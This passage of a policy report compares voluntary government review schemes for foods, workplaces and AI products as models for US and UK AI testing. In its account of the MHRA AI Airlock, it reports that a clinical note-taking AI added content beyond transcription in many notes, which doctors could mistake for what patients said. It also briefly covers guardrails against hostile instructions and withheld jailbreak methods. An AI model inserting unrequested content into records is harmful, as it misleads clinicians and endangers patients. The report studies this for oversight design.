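Customers give companies another reason to consult FDA. GAO found in 2002 that FDA's letter generally helped companies market their products. GAO's *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2008) describes how the Department of Agriculture announced in August 2006 that traces of an engineered rice, which it had not cleared for unrestricted growing, had gotten into ordinary rice. Several countries refused American rice, which threatened exports worth $1.3 billion, although there was no evidence that the engineered rice had harmed anyone. A representative of the rice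 industry told GAO that notifying FDA before marketing would have reduced the losses.

Norfolk's application in Australia and New Zealand is direct evidence that companies use the letter abroad. CAISI and AISI give AI developers nothing comparable to show customers, so an AI company gets less commercial benefit from a successful test.

Consulting also takes little work compared with developing a crop. FDA estimates that a submission takes an average of 150 hours to prepare, excluding the safety tests, most of which a careful company would run anyway. BIO (2017), the biotechnology industry's trade association, said its members didn't find the information requests unduly burdensome, though it wanted the process streamlined where possible.

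### What FDA's questions have achieved

By April 2002 FDA had evaluated 50 engineered foods, and GAO found cases in which FDA's questions had led companies to do more testing. One company assumed it had transferred only a particular stretch of DNA into a tomato. FDA asked for proof, and the company ran tests and found that extra DNA had gone in too. The company then had to check that this DNA hadn't caused unintended changes. Another company had measured tomatine with an unreliable method, and FDA got it to find a better one and repeat the measurements.

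These are good examples of outside experts noticing something a developer had missed. The companies improved their evidence, but GAO doesn't report that either company changed the food. FDA knew of only one case in which a developer had transferred a gene for an allergen, which came from the Brazil nut. That developer found the problem in its own tests and dropped the product before FDA reviewed it.

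FDA discloses a consultation only once it is complete, so there may be other cases with no public record, such as a company abandoning a food because of FDA's questions.

The main criticism of the programme is that FDA relies on the developer's data. According to company officials, FDA had read their summaries and sometimes their fuller interpretations, but never the raw results, which it does review when a company applies to sell a new drug. FDA officials replied that lying to the agency is a crime and that its experts would generally notice problems. The threat of prosecution deters fraud, but it does little to catch honest mistakes that aren't visible in a summary. CAISI and AISI are less exposed to this problem because they test the AI model themselves.

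GAO recommended that FDA check raw data from randomly chosen companies, and FDA agreed that occasional audits would reassure the public. Five years later, FDA had no firm plan to do the audits, citing other priorities and a staff shortage, and GAO closed the recommendation as not implemented. FDA did follow GAO's other recommendation, to explain its decisions in more detail in its memos.

The Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), a consumer group, found more serious problems in the submissions it examined. Three data summaries contained obvious errors that FDA hadn't caught. CSPI also reports that FDA asked developers for more information six times and that they failed to provide it three times. FDA officials had told GAO that companies always cooperated when their data were insufficient. CSPI's count is more specific than the officials' general assurance and deserves more weight,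 though six requests is a very small sample.

FDA could have withheld its letter instead of finishing these evaluations without the missing data, although CSPI thought the agency had little choice. The companies could still have sold the food, but they might have had to explain to customers why FDA still had questions.

### Attempts to make notice compulsory

Opponents of the 1992 policy challenged it in court, but in *Alliance for Bio-Integrity v. Shalala* (2000), a federal district court in Washington ruled for FDA. The court held that the policy was not a binding rule, so FDA had not needed to follow formal rulemaking procedures. It also held that the agency's presumption of safety was not arbitrary.

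Months later, in January 2001, FDA proposed requiring developers to notify it and submit their data at least 120 days before selling an engineered food. FDA had received more than 35,000 comments on its policy, and it expected future crops to raise harder questions. Developers still wouldn't have needed approval, but FDA could have told them in writing that their notice did not adequately support their conclusions. CSPI's *Regulatory gap means GE fods arrive on the market without FDA approval* reports that in May 2002 consumer groups pressed the government to finish the rule, even though they considered it only a small step.

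FDA had still not finished the rule by July 2008, when officials told GAO that the voluntary process was working well and the rule might no longer be necessary. A representative of US grocery manufacturers disagreed, and wanted compulsory safety assessments so that the public could be confident in any food that entered the supply by accident. The programme remains voluntary.

FDA's high participation rate supports arguments both for and against making consultation mandatory. If nearly all developers already consult, a mandate is not urgent. But it would also add little burden for most developers, and it would cover the rare company that might otherwise not consult.

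In 2024 FDA began offering developers of some genome-edited plants a voluntary meeting as a lighter alternative to the full consultation. Genome editing changes a plant's DNA at a chosen point, often without adding a gene from another species. FDA's guidance keeps the full consultation for edited plants with characteristics that may raise safety questions. FDA lists the meetings publicly, but Daily Intake's *FDA Updates Guidance on Premarket Engagement for Genome-Edited Plant Varieties* (2024) points out that a meeting doesn't mean FDA has evaluated the developer's safety assessment. A buyer who sees a food on the list could easily mistake the listing for proof of that evaluation.

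### What the safety record can prove

FDA's best reply to its critics is the good safety record of engineered foods. In testimony, FDA quoted a National Research Council committee that was "not aware of any evidence" that genetic modification had made any food on the market unsafe to eat. In a 2008 report, GAO likewise found no evidence that six unauthorised releases of engineered crops into food, animal feed, or crops meant for either had affected anyone's health.

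This is strong evidence against obvious, immediate harm, such as severe allergic reactions in many people, but much weaker evidence against a slight rise in a common disease over 20 years. The experts GAO consulted in 2002 thought monitoring for such effects was practically impossible. Engineered foods weren't labelled, so researchers couldn't reliably identify people who had avoided them, and little was known about the long-term effects of ordinary foods either. Congress passed a law in 2016 requiring disclosure of engineered ingredients, but this removes only part of the difficulty. The experts also considered monitoring unnecessary, because nobody had a plausible theory of how these foods would cause long-term harm.

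The weakness matters because the 1992 policy relied partly on problems coming to light after sale, which is one of the assumptions Pelletier (2015) lists in *Nutrition Science and Policy*. FDA can act against a harmful food after people have started eating it, but only if someone can trace the harm to the food.

The number of foods also limits what can be concluded from the record. If 180 engineered foods had reached the market and each had an independent 1.7% chance of causing harm that someone would notice, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no harm. The record is less informative about new kinds of food, because 48 of the 62 modifications FDA had evaluated by 2002 helped crops survive insects, viruses or weedkillers, and only a few changed a food's composition.

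Even a perfect safety record wouldn't show that the consultations had made the food safer. Companies had their own reasons to test, and most of these foods might have been just as safe without FDA's questions. The obvious check would be to compare them with engineered foods whose developers hadn't consulted FDA, but there are few such foods, if any.

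## Free workplace safety advice from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration

The effect of free workplace safety advice is easier to study than that of FDA's consultations, because many employers never ask for the advice. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the part of the US Department of Labor that sets workplace safety rules, has funded free advice for smaller employers since 1975. OSHA also enforces the rules through inspections and penalties, and it keeps this work separate from the advice.

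According to OSHA's *On-Site Consultation Program*, the advisory service operates in every state. A state agency or university runs it, and the federal government normally pays 90% of the cost. OSHA's *Consultation Agreements* (2000) states that the government raised its share to that level in 1977 to persuade more states to join. Small employers in dangerous industries get priority, partly because they may be unable to afford a private consultant.

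### A visit from request to correction

The Electronic Code of Federal Regulations' *29 CFR 1908 Consultation Agreements* (2024) sets out the rules for a visit. Suppose a furniture maker with 40 employees asks its state programme for help with noise. The company can limit the visit to noise or ask for a review of the whole workshop. Before the visit, it must agree to let the consultant talk to individual employees. The programme also explains that the company will have to correct any serious hazard the consultant finds.

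The consultant starts with a meeting, then reviews the company's safety programme, walks through the workshop and measures the noise. If the workers have a union, its representative can come along. Otherwise, the consultant talks to a reasonable number of workers. The consultant also notices a saw without a guard. The company asked only about noise, but the consultant has to treat any other hazard seen during the visit as if the company had asked about it.

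The consultant tells the company which hazards an inspector would probably classify as serious, and helps it plan how to correct each one by an agreed date. In this case, they agree that the company will fit a guard by April 1. The consultant then sends a written report with suggested corrections. If the company disagrees with a finding or a date, it has 15 working days to ask to discuss it with the consultant's manager.

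The company must also post a list of the serious hazards and their correction dates where the affected workers can see it. The list stays up for three working days or until the hazards are corrected, whichever is longer. If the company can't correct a hazard on time, for example because a machine guard arrives late, it can get an extension as long as it has tried in good faith and is protecting its workers in the meantime. Once it has corrected all the hazards, it confirms this in writing, unless the consultant has already seen the corrections.

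If a consultant finds an imminent danger, such as a trench about to collapse on the people in it, the employer must remove workers immediately and can't negotiate a correction date. If the employer doesn't remove them, the consultant must tell both the workers and the enforcement authority.

### The duty to correct serious hazards

An employer chooses whether to invite a consultant, and it can narrow the visit or end it early. But if the consultant finds a serious hazard, the employer must correct it by a deadline. If the employer misses the deadline, the programme's manager must notify the enforcement authority, which decides whether to act.

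The employer already had to correct any serious hazard, since by definition an inspector would treat it as a serious violation of existing rules. By accepting a visit, the employer swaps the risk of a penalty for a deadline. It can still ignore the consultant's advice on minor hazards and choose how to correct serious ones.

CAISI could ask AI developers for a similar promise to fix serious flaws, but the two sides would first have to agree on what counts as serious. OSHA's consultants can rely on existing safety rules.

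The programme is weak at checking that employers have made the corrections. OSHA's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* reports 19,361 initial visits and 1,759 follow-up visits in the 2025 fiscal year, or one follow-up for every 11 initial visits. Consultants see some corrections during the first visit, but for many others the programme relies on the employer's word. The posted list of hazards and correction dates helps, because a worker using a saw can easily tell whether it has a guard. If the guard is still missing after the correction date, the worker can file a complaint, which can lead to an inspection.

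### Exemption from routine inspections

Small employers can earn a period without routine inspections through the Safety and Health Achievement Recognition Program. A consultant must examine the whole workplace, and the employer must correct every hazard found, not only the serious ones, and run an effective safety programme. The employer must also agree to invite the consultant back if it makes major changes that could create new hazards.

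OSHA can postpone routine inspections while the employer works towards these requirements. Once the employer meets them, OSHA exempts the workplace from routine inspections for at least a year. Inspectors still come after a death, a formal complaint or a report of imminent danger.

The exemption is a reward that costs the government little and lets inspectors spend more time on worse workplaces, but few employers earn it. In the 2025 fiscal year, the programme had 1,016 workplaces nationwide, about one for every 19 initial visits. Most employers that invite a consultant therefore get only a brief delay. Under OSHA's *Relationship to enforcement*, the agency normally postpones a routine inspection of the conditions covered by a visit until the last correction date has passed.

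### Visits, hazards and cost

Consultants made 22,199 visits in the 2025 fiscal year, including training visits. According to Department of Labor (2025) figures, they averaged nearly 24,000 a year over the previous decade, and 98% of visits went to workplaces with 250 or fewer employees. The annual number has fallen by about a fifth since 2016, when it was nearly 28,000.

In that earlier year they found more than 106,000 hazards, or almost four per visit, according to BIC Magazine (2017). Since 1975, OSHA has counted nearly 1.4 million visits and more than 6.2 million hazards.

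Federal funding was $61.3 million in the 2025 fiscal year, or about $2,800 per visit, and $63.2 million in 2026. OSHA estimates that the programme produces $1.5 billion in benefits a year, including fewer injuries and lower compensation costs, which would be about $24 for every federal dollar. But any such estimate depends on how many injuries the visits prevent, and a count of hazards can't measure that, because a hazard such as a missing saw guard might never have injured anyone.

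### Random inspections in California

The best evidence on injuries comes from inspections, which carry the threat of a penalty. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 California workplaces that the state had randomly chosen for inspection with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. Levine (2012) told a congressional committee that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. The researchers found no effect on employment, wages or the firms' survival.

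Random selection matters because inspectors usually choose workplaces for a reason. *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections on occupational health*, which covers 31 publications from Europe and North America, notes that high-risk workplaces typically get priority. If inspectors visit a factory after an unusually bad year, injuries will probably fall the next year even if the inspection has no effect. According to *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014), comparisons without random selection can therefore produce "highly inaccurate results", even when researchers adjust for known differences between workplaces. In California, inspectors visited workplaces chosen at random from those eligible.

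Costs fell more than injuries did. If both figures are accurate, the average injury at an inspected workplace cost about 19% less (0.74/0.91 ≈ 0.81), which suggests that inspections prevented severe injuries in particular. This is less certain than the fall in injuries, because a few very expensive claims can change the total cost a lot.

The study can't show how much of the improvement came from advice, because an inspector tells the employer what is wrong, as a consultant does, but can also impose a penalty. Some employers may have fixed hazards because they learned about them from the inspector, and others because they feared a fine. The random selection also included employers that would never have invited a consultant.

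### Washington's comparison of advice and enforcement

Washington State's researchers have studied how enforcement and consultation visits affect workers' compensation claims. *Workplace health and safety regulations* (Baggs, Silverstein and Foley, 2003) examined the effect on claims rates. *The impact of regulatory enforcement and consultation visits on workers' compensation claims* (Foley, Fan and colleagues, 2012) extended the work to claims costs and covered 1999 to 2008. The state has analysed the link between visits and claims every year since 2002, according to *DOSH Compliance and Consultation Visits and Compensable Claims Rates in Washington State* (Foley, 2020).

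This research addresses a more useful question for judging advice, but its design is weaker than the California study's. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, a systematic review, classes the 2012 Washington study as a controlled before-and-after comparison, which means it compared changes in claims between workplaces that had a visit and workplaces that didn't. Employers requested the consultation visits, so the visits weren't randomly assigned.

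Suppose every employer starts with five injuries a year per 100 workers. Half have just decided to take safety seriously and will get down to four over the next year with or without help, while the other half will stay at five. If only the first group invites consultants, injuries will fall by 20% at the workplaces with visits and not at all at the others, even if the consultants achieve nothing. The duty to correct serious hazards probably makes this problem worse, because an employer that doesn't intend to fix anything has a good reason not to ask for a visit.

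Self-selection can also hide a benefit, because a careful employer may already have dealt with its worst hazards and have little left to improve. A visit could also make workers more aware of their right to claim compensation, which would raise recorded claims even if the workplace had become safer. Researchers can adjust for an employer's size, industry and past claims, but they can't easily measure how much its owner cares about safety.

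Advice alone therefore hasn't been shown to reduce injuries with nearly the reliability of the California result. Even a well-designed study of OSHA's consultations wouldn't quite test advice alone, because employers know that the programme will report them if they leave a serious hazard uncorrected. OSHA was more confident in *On-site Consultation*, an archived 2016 page, where it told employers that using the service "lowers injury and illness rates".

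The visits probably still prevent some injuries. A guard makes a saw safer, and a small company may not have known that it needed one. The main uncertainties are how many of these corrections employers would have made anyway and how often they let the hazards return.

Inspections may have an advantage because they reach employers who weren't thinking about safety. Barbara Silverstein, who worked on both Washington studies, told EHS Today that a serious injury or an inspection "can really get their attention". An employer that invites a consultant is already paying attention, so information may help it more. The threat of a penalty probably has more effect on employers that would never have asked for a consultant.

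A state could measure the effect of consultation more reliably by randomly choosing which employers get a visit immediately, among those with equally urgent requests. The others would get a visit a few months later, and researchers could compare the two groups' injuries in the meantime. The result would apply only to employers that ask for help, but those are the ones the programme serves. OSHA's current evaluation of its recognition programme for construction firms will instead compare small contractors that take part with some that don't, so self-selection will be a problem there too.

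### Keeping advisers apart from inspectors

The consultation service has its own managers and normally can't give inspectors a consultant's file, or even the name of an employer that asked for help, for use in enforcement. The main exceptions are when an employer fails to correct a serious hazard or imminent danger, or wants to delay an inspection or be exempt from one. By contrast, in June 2026 the US Commerce Department tested Claude Fable 5 through CAISI and also ordered the restrictions that took it offline.

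In 1999, OSHA proposed weakening this separation by requiring states to hand over a consultant's report on request if it was relevant to an enforcement case. OSHA expected to use this power very rarely, but many employers said they wouldn't use the service without confidentiality, and several state agencies also objected. OSHA dropped the proposal from its final rule in 2000. It can now get the report from the employer if it independently finds reason to believe that the employer left a serious hazard uncorrected, allowed it to return, or lied to the programme.

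The employers had an interest in making the threat sound serious, and not all of their predictions were right. Some warned that requiring them to post the list of hazards would undermine the programme, but OSHA noted that some states already required employers to post or share the findings, without harm to their programmes. OSHA's milestones for total visits suggest that the posting rule, which took effect in December 2000, did little damage. Consultants averaged about 31,000 visits a year both from 1986 to 1994 and from 1994 to 2010. This is only rough evidence, because if employers were waiting for visits, demand could have fallen without reducing the number of visits.

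An employer has more to fear from an inspector reading a consultant's reports than from a list posted on the wall. A company that expects an inspector to read the report may hide its most dangerous machine from the consultant or never ask for help. So OSHA was probably right to protect the reports, even without proof that participation would have collapsed otherwise.

The separation has drawbacks. Inspectors can't use what consultants learn to choose which workplaces to visit, so they may spend a day at a safe factory while a consultant knows of a much worse one nearby. The public can't find out which employers had serious hazards. Workers may also have to wait until the correction date for a permanent repair, though the employer must protect them in the meantime.

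The separation between consultation and enforcement protects an employer from being reported for asking for advice, but it doesn't guarantee that the advice is correct. A consultant's opinion doesn't bind an inspector, and an employer can't defend itself by arguing that the consultant missed a hazard. The employer may choose to show the inspector the consultant's report, and if it is following the advice in good faith, OSHA can reduce the penalty to the minimum.

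In March 2026, OSHA launched an initiative to have inspectors themselves give more advice. Chemical Processing's *OSHA Launches Initiative to Expand Compliance Assistance for Employers* describes plans to train inspectors to help employers during inspections. This reaches employers that would never invite a consultant. But it can't replace a confidential visit, because an employer may be reluctant to ask an inspector about a hazard the inspector hasn't noticed.

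For the 2027 fiscal year, the administration proposed keeping the consultation budget the same and moving 39 enforcement positions to compliance assistance. ISHN, a trade publication, reported that the plan included 22,040 inspections, 27% fewer than in 2025. This cut could weaken the consultation programme even with its budget intact, because when inspections are less likely, employers have less reason to invite a consultant and an exemption from routine inspections is less valuable.

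## Government testing of AI in face recognition, finance and medicine

NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, tests face recognition software for free. It publishes every result under the developer's name, whereas OSHA's consultants don't publish what they find at an employer's workplace.

Regulators in finance and medicine have also tried working with companies on AI products. In the UK, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) runs AI Live Testing for financial firms, and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) runs the AI Airlock for medical products. From 2017 to 2022, FDA, which also runs the food consultations, tried out a scheme for assessing software companies instead of individual devices. All four programmes are voluntary, but they offer companies very different terms:

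| Programme | Cost to the firm | Who sees the results | After a bad result | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST face recognition tests | No fee; the firm adapts its software to NIST's interface | Everyone, with the developer's name | A low published rank; the firm can try again after four months | 451 developers in one test |
| FCA AI Live Testing | Mainly its own staff time and development | The firm, the FCA and a contractor; the public gets general lessons | No set penalty; financial rules still apply | 15 places in two rounds |
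| MHRA AI Airlock | No fee; the firm pays for its own tests and data | Everyone, through reports that name the products | No set penalty; medical device rules still apply | 11 innovators in two phases |
| FDA precertification pilot | Staff time and internal data | The firm and FDA; the public got general findings | None; devices went through the usual review | 9 companies |

### How NIST tests face recognition

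Any organisation in the world can enter the tests, according to NIST's *Concept, Evaluation Plan and API*. A developer adapts its software to NIST's published interface, checks that it runs, encrypts it and submits it. NIST runs the software on its own computers, using photographs that the developers never see. The developer supplies compiled code, so it doesn't have to reveal how its algorithm works.

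Developers can't take part in NIST's face recognition tests anonymously. Under the *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (2021), a developer can withdraw only until NIST receives its software. After that, NIST publishes whatever it finds. If developers could withdraw after seeing their scores, the published table would list mainly those that had done well.

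NIST runs two main kinds of test. In verification, the software compares two photographs, as a passport gate does, and decides whether they show the same person. In identification, it searches a database for a match, as police do with a picture of a suspect. In either test, the software can fail to match two pictures of the same person or wrongly match pictures of different people.

Suppose NIST gives an algorithm 10,000 pairs of photographs, each pair showing the same person, and the algorithm rejects 50 pairs. Its false non-match rate is 0.5%. If NIST also gives it a million pairs showing different people and it accepts ten, its false match rate is 0.001%, or one in 100,000.

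These rates depend on each other. The algorithm gives each pair a similarity score, and its user sets the minimum score that counts as a match. A border agency could raise that minimum until the algorithm accepts only one of the million false pairs, but it might then reject 90 genuine pairs instead of 50. Neither rate means much alone, because software that rejected every pair would never make a false match.

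Even a tiny false match rate is a problem when searching a large database. At a rate of one in 100,000, comparing a suspect's picture with pictures of a million strangers would produce about ten false matches.

### The 2019 findings on race and sex

On December 19, 2019, NIST published tests of nearly 200 face recognition algorithms from nearly 100 developers, using more than 18 million photographs of over 8 million people. When checking whether two photographs showed the same person, most of the algorithms wrongly matched Asian and Black faces more often than white ones. The error rate was often 10 to 100 times higher, depending on the algorithm. With a hundredfold difference, a passport gate that lets through one white impostor in 100,000 would let through one Black impostor in 1,000.

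In database searches, false matches were most common for Black women. A false match in a police search can make an innocent person a suspect. Some algorithms from Asian developers showed no large gap in false match rates between Asian and white faces, which suggests that the choice of training photographs partly explains the gap in other algorithms.

Accuracy has kept improving since then, and Biometric Update's *NIST facial recognition evaluations showcase accuracy gains, new developers* reported better overall match rates in the July 2024 results. But an overall rate can improve while the relative gap between groups stays the same or widens. If false matches fell from 10 to 5 per million for one group and from 1,000 to 900 for another, the ratio between them would rise from 100 to 180.

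### Whether publication improved the software

NIST can't stop anyone from selling face recognition software, but developers have a strong commercial reason to care about their results. According to Biometric Update's *What are NIST evaluation tests for facial recognition algorithms*, many public and private buyers expect a NIST evaluation, and some contracts require one. Developers also use the rankings in their marketing. Neurotechnology, for example, advertises its position on its website, where it puts the number of developers in NIST's verification table at 451.

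Developers can also respond to a poor score by changing their algorithm and resubmitting it to see whether its ranking improves. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Ongoing* allows a new submission every four months in the main tests. In March 2026, half a dozen developers returned with new software, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. One of them, ROC, did very well, but the top rankings otherwise changed little from January.

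It is still difficult to say how much of the improvement came from publishing the results. Deep learning transformed image recognition in the same years, and developers would have adopted it without public rankings. Comparing the tested companies with those that stayed out would help, but there may be too few that did. ID Tech Wire (2024) reports that NIST's identification results cover a substantial majority of the industry.

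By 2019, developers had been competing for years on overall accuracy, but most of their algorithms still had large gaps in error rates between racial groups, as one would expect if publication mainly improves whatever the ranking measures. The gaps also give NIST a good reason to publish error rates for each group, since a buyer can't demand a smaller gap without knowing how big it is.

NIST tests the software a developer submits, which may differ from the product the developer sells. The agreement requires a stable program but allows prototypes. A developer could submit an algorithm that is too slow or expensive for its ordinary product, then advertise the score. Buyers can protect themselves by requiring the tested version in their contracts. Even that version may do worse with a badly placed camera.

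NIST has also decided to set a minimum accuracy for entry to the identification test, according to Biometric Update's *What is the FRVT*. This will save NIST from testing very inaccurate software. But if NIST doesn't list the developers that fall short, buyers won't be able to tell a company that failed from one that never applied.

### The FCA's AI Live Testing

The FCA's AI Live Testing is for financial firms that have already built an AI system and want to use it with real customers or in their business. A&O Shearman's *UK FCA publishes feedback statement on AI live testing service* (2025) describes it as voluntary, with competitive selection. The FCA offers a separate service, the Supercharged Sandbox, to firms that are still experimenting.

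Many firms build a promising prototype but are afraid to launch it. Finadium's *Firms think UK FCA’s AI Live Testing could help overcome “PoC paralysis”* describes their worries about being the first to use a new kind of AI. A bank that goes first may find out only after launch that the FCA objects, while its competitors learn from its mistake without taking the same risk.

The first firms joined in October 2025. Financial Planning Today's *FCA selects more firms for AI live testing* lists seven, including NatWest, Monzo and Santander. In April 2026 the FCA announced "eight new firms", including Barclays, Experian and UBS, but one of them, Scottish Widows, had also been in the first group. The two rounds therefore cover 14 firms, a tiny share of the financial industry.

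These firms work with the FCA's staff and Advai, a London company that specialises in testing AI. According to the FCA, the firms get help with governance, risk management and monitoring a system once it is in use. For a bank's chatbot, this could mean deciding what counts as a bad answer, how often staff should check for one, and who has the authority to switch it off.

The FCA gives this advice privately. It planned to share general lessons with other firms in a report on good and poor practice later in 2026, according to FX News Group's *Barclays, Experian, Lloyds, and UBS chosen by FCA to live test AI*.

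### What protection the firms get

Participating firms must still follow the ordinary rules. Burges Salmon's *AI Live Testing* explains that the FCA plans no special AI regulations because it thinks existing ones cover many of the risks. Under the Consumer Duty, a firm's products and communications must meet its customers' needs. Senior managers are also personally accountable for the safe use of AI. If a bank's chatbot gave customers bad advice during a test, the bank couldn't use the FCA's help in preparing for it as an excuse.

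When the FCA consulted on the programme, respondents also asked for what the FCA summarised as "regulatory comfort", possibly in the form of individual guidance. Such guidance would be valuable because, under the FCA's handbook, a firm that follows written individual guidance in the circumstances it was meant for can expect the FCA to treat it as having complied with the rule the guidance covers, although customers could still sue. An informal conversation with the testing team gives a firm much less to rely on.

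Burges Salmon reports that most responses to the consultation, 52 of them, came from firms the FCA doesn't regulate. AI suppliers benefit from anything that makes banks more willing to buy their products. A bank might care less about reassurance, or worry more about showing an unfinished system to the FCA, which can fine it.

The second group's systems include AI agents, small language models and "neurosymbolic" AI, which combines machine learning with explicit rules. Few results are available yet. According to The Paypers' *FCA selects second cohort for AI Live Testing programme*, testing was due to finish by the end of 2026, with an evaluation to follow in the first quarter of 2027. Until then, the main evidence that firms find the programme useful is that large banks have joined, and that Scottish Widows has joined twice.

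### The AI Airlock

The MHRA regulates medical devices in the UK, including software with a medical purpose. It started the AI Airlock in spring 2024 to learn where rules written for unchanging devices don't work for AI. Companies that take part get expert advice, and the MHRA uses what it learns to plan new guidance.

Companies pay no fee to join the MHRA's AI Airlock, but taking part can still be expensive because the terms in *AI Airlock Phase 2 application* require them to pay for their own tests and find their own data. They and the MHRA sign confidentiality agreements, and each company contributes to a public report in return for access to the regulator.

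The pilot attracted 40 applications. The MHRA accepted five, and four companies completed the pilot. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) gives the results of the second phase, which attracted 51 applications, three-quarters from small or very small businesses. The MHRA chose seven products, but only three went through software tests. Experts discussed the other four in one-day workshops, using scenarios and figures that the companies supplied.

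TORTUS, one of the three, listens to a medical appointment and drafts the doctor's notes. A tool that only writes down what was said faces lighter regulation than one that suggests a diagnosis. The tests found signs that TORTUS had gone beyond note-taking in about 39% of real-world notes with its guardrails off and 20% with them on. Many of these additions may have been harmless, but the company hadn't designed its product to make them, and a doctor could mistake one for something the patient had said.

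The company tested two safety mechanisms, first in a controlled setting and then on real-world notes, without affecting anyone's care. One, called the Shell, removed invented content in both settings. The other was meant to stop users from manipulating the model with hostile instructions. It greatly reduced out-of-scope output in the controlled tests but made no significant difference on real-world notes, because doctors weren't trying to manipulate the tool. The fall from 39% to 20% therefore probably came from the Shell or some other control.

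Testing an AI product mainly by attacking it shows what a malicious user could do, but it can miss failures that happen with cooperative users. Protections against attacks may not prevent those failures.

TORTUS had a precision of 0.989, meaning that roughly one in 90 of the items it produced was wrong. Workshop participants expected that doctors would come to trust notes this accurate and check them less carefully, so the remaining errors would be more likely to get through. They suggested tracking how long doctors spend reviewing each note and how much of it they change. The clinicians admitted that they couldn't guarantee 99% accuracy in their own transcription, so perfection isn't the right standard for the tool.

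The workshop on Numan's weight-loss assistant considered a product that could become a medical device without anyone deciding that it should. General diet advice seemed fine to the participants, but their view changed when the assistant also remembered a user's symptoms, explained that person's blood results and worked alongside a clinic. Each feature was low-risk on its own, so a company that reviews only one new feature at a time could fail to notice the product becoming a medical device.

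Octopath, software that looks for cancer in tissue samples, may be more accurate than the human experts it is compared with. Its makers said it found 32% more dividing cells than pathologists did, and that chemical staining confirmed many of the extra ones. If they are right, a test that treats the pathologists' count as correct would penalize the software for finding cells they missed.

### What the Airlock has changed

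The MHRA advised on the tests, but the companies ran them and analysed the results, according to its *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report*. The regulator therefore depends on the developer's data, a weakness the programme shares with the FDA's food consultations. The risk is smaller here because the Airlock doesn't decide whether a product is safe to sell, and because TORTUS' makers were willing to publish an unflattering figure.

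The clearest sign that testing has affected the rules concerns updates. AI products change often, and companies don't know which changes require a new assessment. One answer is a predetermined change control plan, in which a company and its assessor agree in advance which updates the company may make and what tests each must pass. The NHS wrote such a plan for a tool that summarises patients' hospital stays. An update can't go ahead if it makes the tool invent more facts than the plan allows.

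While the MHRA was still writing its report, the government published draft regulations that allow these plans. The Airlock was not solely responsible for this, because the MHRA was already working on the idea with regulators abroad. The draft excludes general diagnostic tests, including PANProfiler, the Airlock product whose makers had studied whether an improved version needed a new assessment.

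An independent evaluation by the research agency Woodnewton found that participants were very satisfied with the programme but wanted it to produce clearer guidance. They also thought six months was too short, and the MHRA's own technical experts recommended six to 12 months of testing. The MHRA now has £1.2 million a year for three years, so it can plan longer tests. It opened the third phase on October 6, 2026, which, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock*, focuses on monitoring products after they go on sale. The findings from the first two phases still aren't formal guidance, so a company that follows them has no guarantee that the MHRA will approve of what it does.

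### FDA's precertification pilot

In 2017 the FDA, which also regulates medical devices, began testing whether it could examine a software company's way of working once, then review each of its products more lightly. Software companies may update a product every few weeks, while the law on medical devices dates mainly from 1976.

FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?* describes Pre-Cert's planned steps. FDA would first appraise the company, including how it tests software and handles complaints. It would then decide whether a particular product needed review before sale and, if so, carry out a shorter one. The company would later monitor how the product performed in use.

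Nine companies took part because FDA could not include more without approval from the White House budget office. US government agencies need that approval before they put identical questions to ten or more organisations.

The FDA first tried the method on old applications. Its staff replaced some of the usual software documents with a summary of the company's appraisal and checked whether a reviewer could still reach a decision. Either a bare statement that the company had passed or a full report could work. A medium-length summary was the worst option because it raised more questions than it answered.

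FDA then wanted to compare the new method with ordinary reviews of new products. FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022) explains why this went badly. The pilot could use only one legal route, De Novo, which is for new types of device with low or moderate risk, and the nine companies had few suitable products. When FDA approves a device by this route, it sets conditions for later devices of the same type, so conditions written for the pilot would have applied to competitors that had never joined it.

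FDA also couldn't make the companies provide more than the law already required. They volunteered a lot of extra information, but each measured its work differently. FDA collected 250 indicators from the companies, public comments and published research, and sorted them into nine groups, such as complaints, defects and security. It never found a consistent way to use them to judge a company.

In September 2022, FDA ended the Pre-Cert pilot, concluded that the scheme was impractical under existing law, and said a new approach would need legislation. RAPS's *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report* mentions an expert who had warned early on that FDA lacked the authority and felt vindicated.

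New legislation letting FDA demand the same data from every company, and apply special conditions only to those in the scheme, would have solved some of these problems. But FDA could have chosen criteria for its appraisals without new legislation. It had deliberately started without fixed criteria, to avoid settling on a design too early, and the results were too vague to support decisions.

FDA also found that appraising a company couldn't replace checking the clinical performance and cybersecurity of every moderate-risk device. A new law wouldn't change this, because a well-run company can still make a product that doesn't work. Similarly, companies promise good internal controls under the White House Accord on AI, but an auditor who confirms that those controls exist still needs to know what the model can do.

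No company suffered for doing badly in the pilot. Every real application went through the normal process regardless of the appraisal results, and the FDA kept the companies' commercial information confidential. This made it easy for companies to be candid, but it also meant that those with good appraisals didn't get faster approval, and that the public couldn't learn which of the nine had weak practices.

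### Named results and private feedback

NIST can give companies a reason to improve without having the power to punish them, because it tells their customers how they did. This works well for face recognition because every developer takes the same test, the score measures something customers want, and there are hundreds of products to choose from. It would work less well in the Airlock, where each of the seven products raised different questions and a hospital couldn't use a table of scores to choose between a note-taking tool and a cancer test.

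These programmes suggest that publishing results deters fewer companies from volunteering than regulators often fear. NIST's face recognition tests attract most of the industry, and the Airlock had seven times as many applicants as places, even though applicants knew they would have to contribute to published reports. But NIST's participants need a score to win contracts, and the Airlock lets companies write up their own findings, so neither programme shows that a bank would volunteer if the FCA planned to publish every flaw it found.

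Some findings still need to stay private, such as an unfixed weakness in a bank's fraud detection. A regulator can often publish the score but withhold the attack method, as AISI does with jailbreaks. CAISI could do the same if officials let it, since its parent agency has long published results that name the companies tested.

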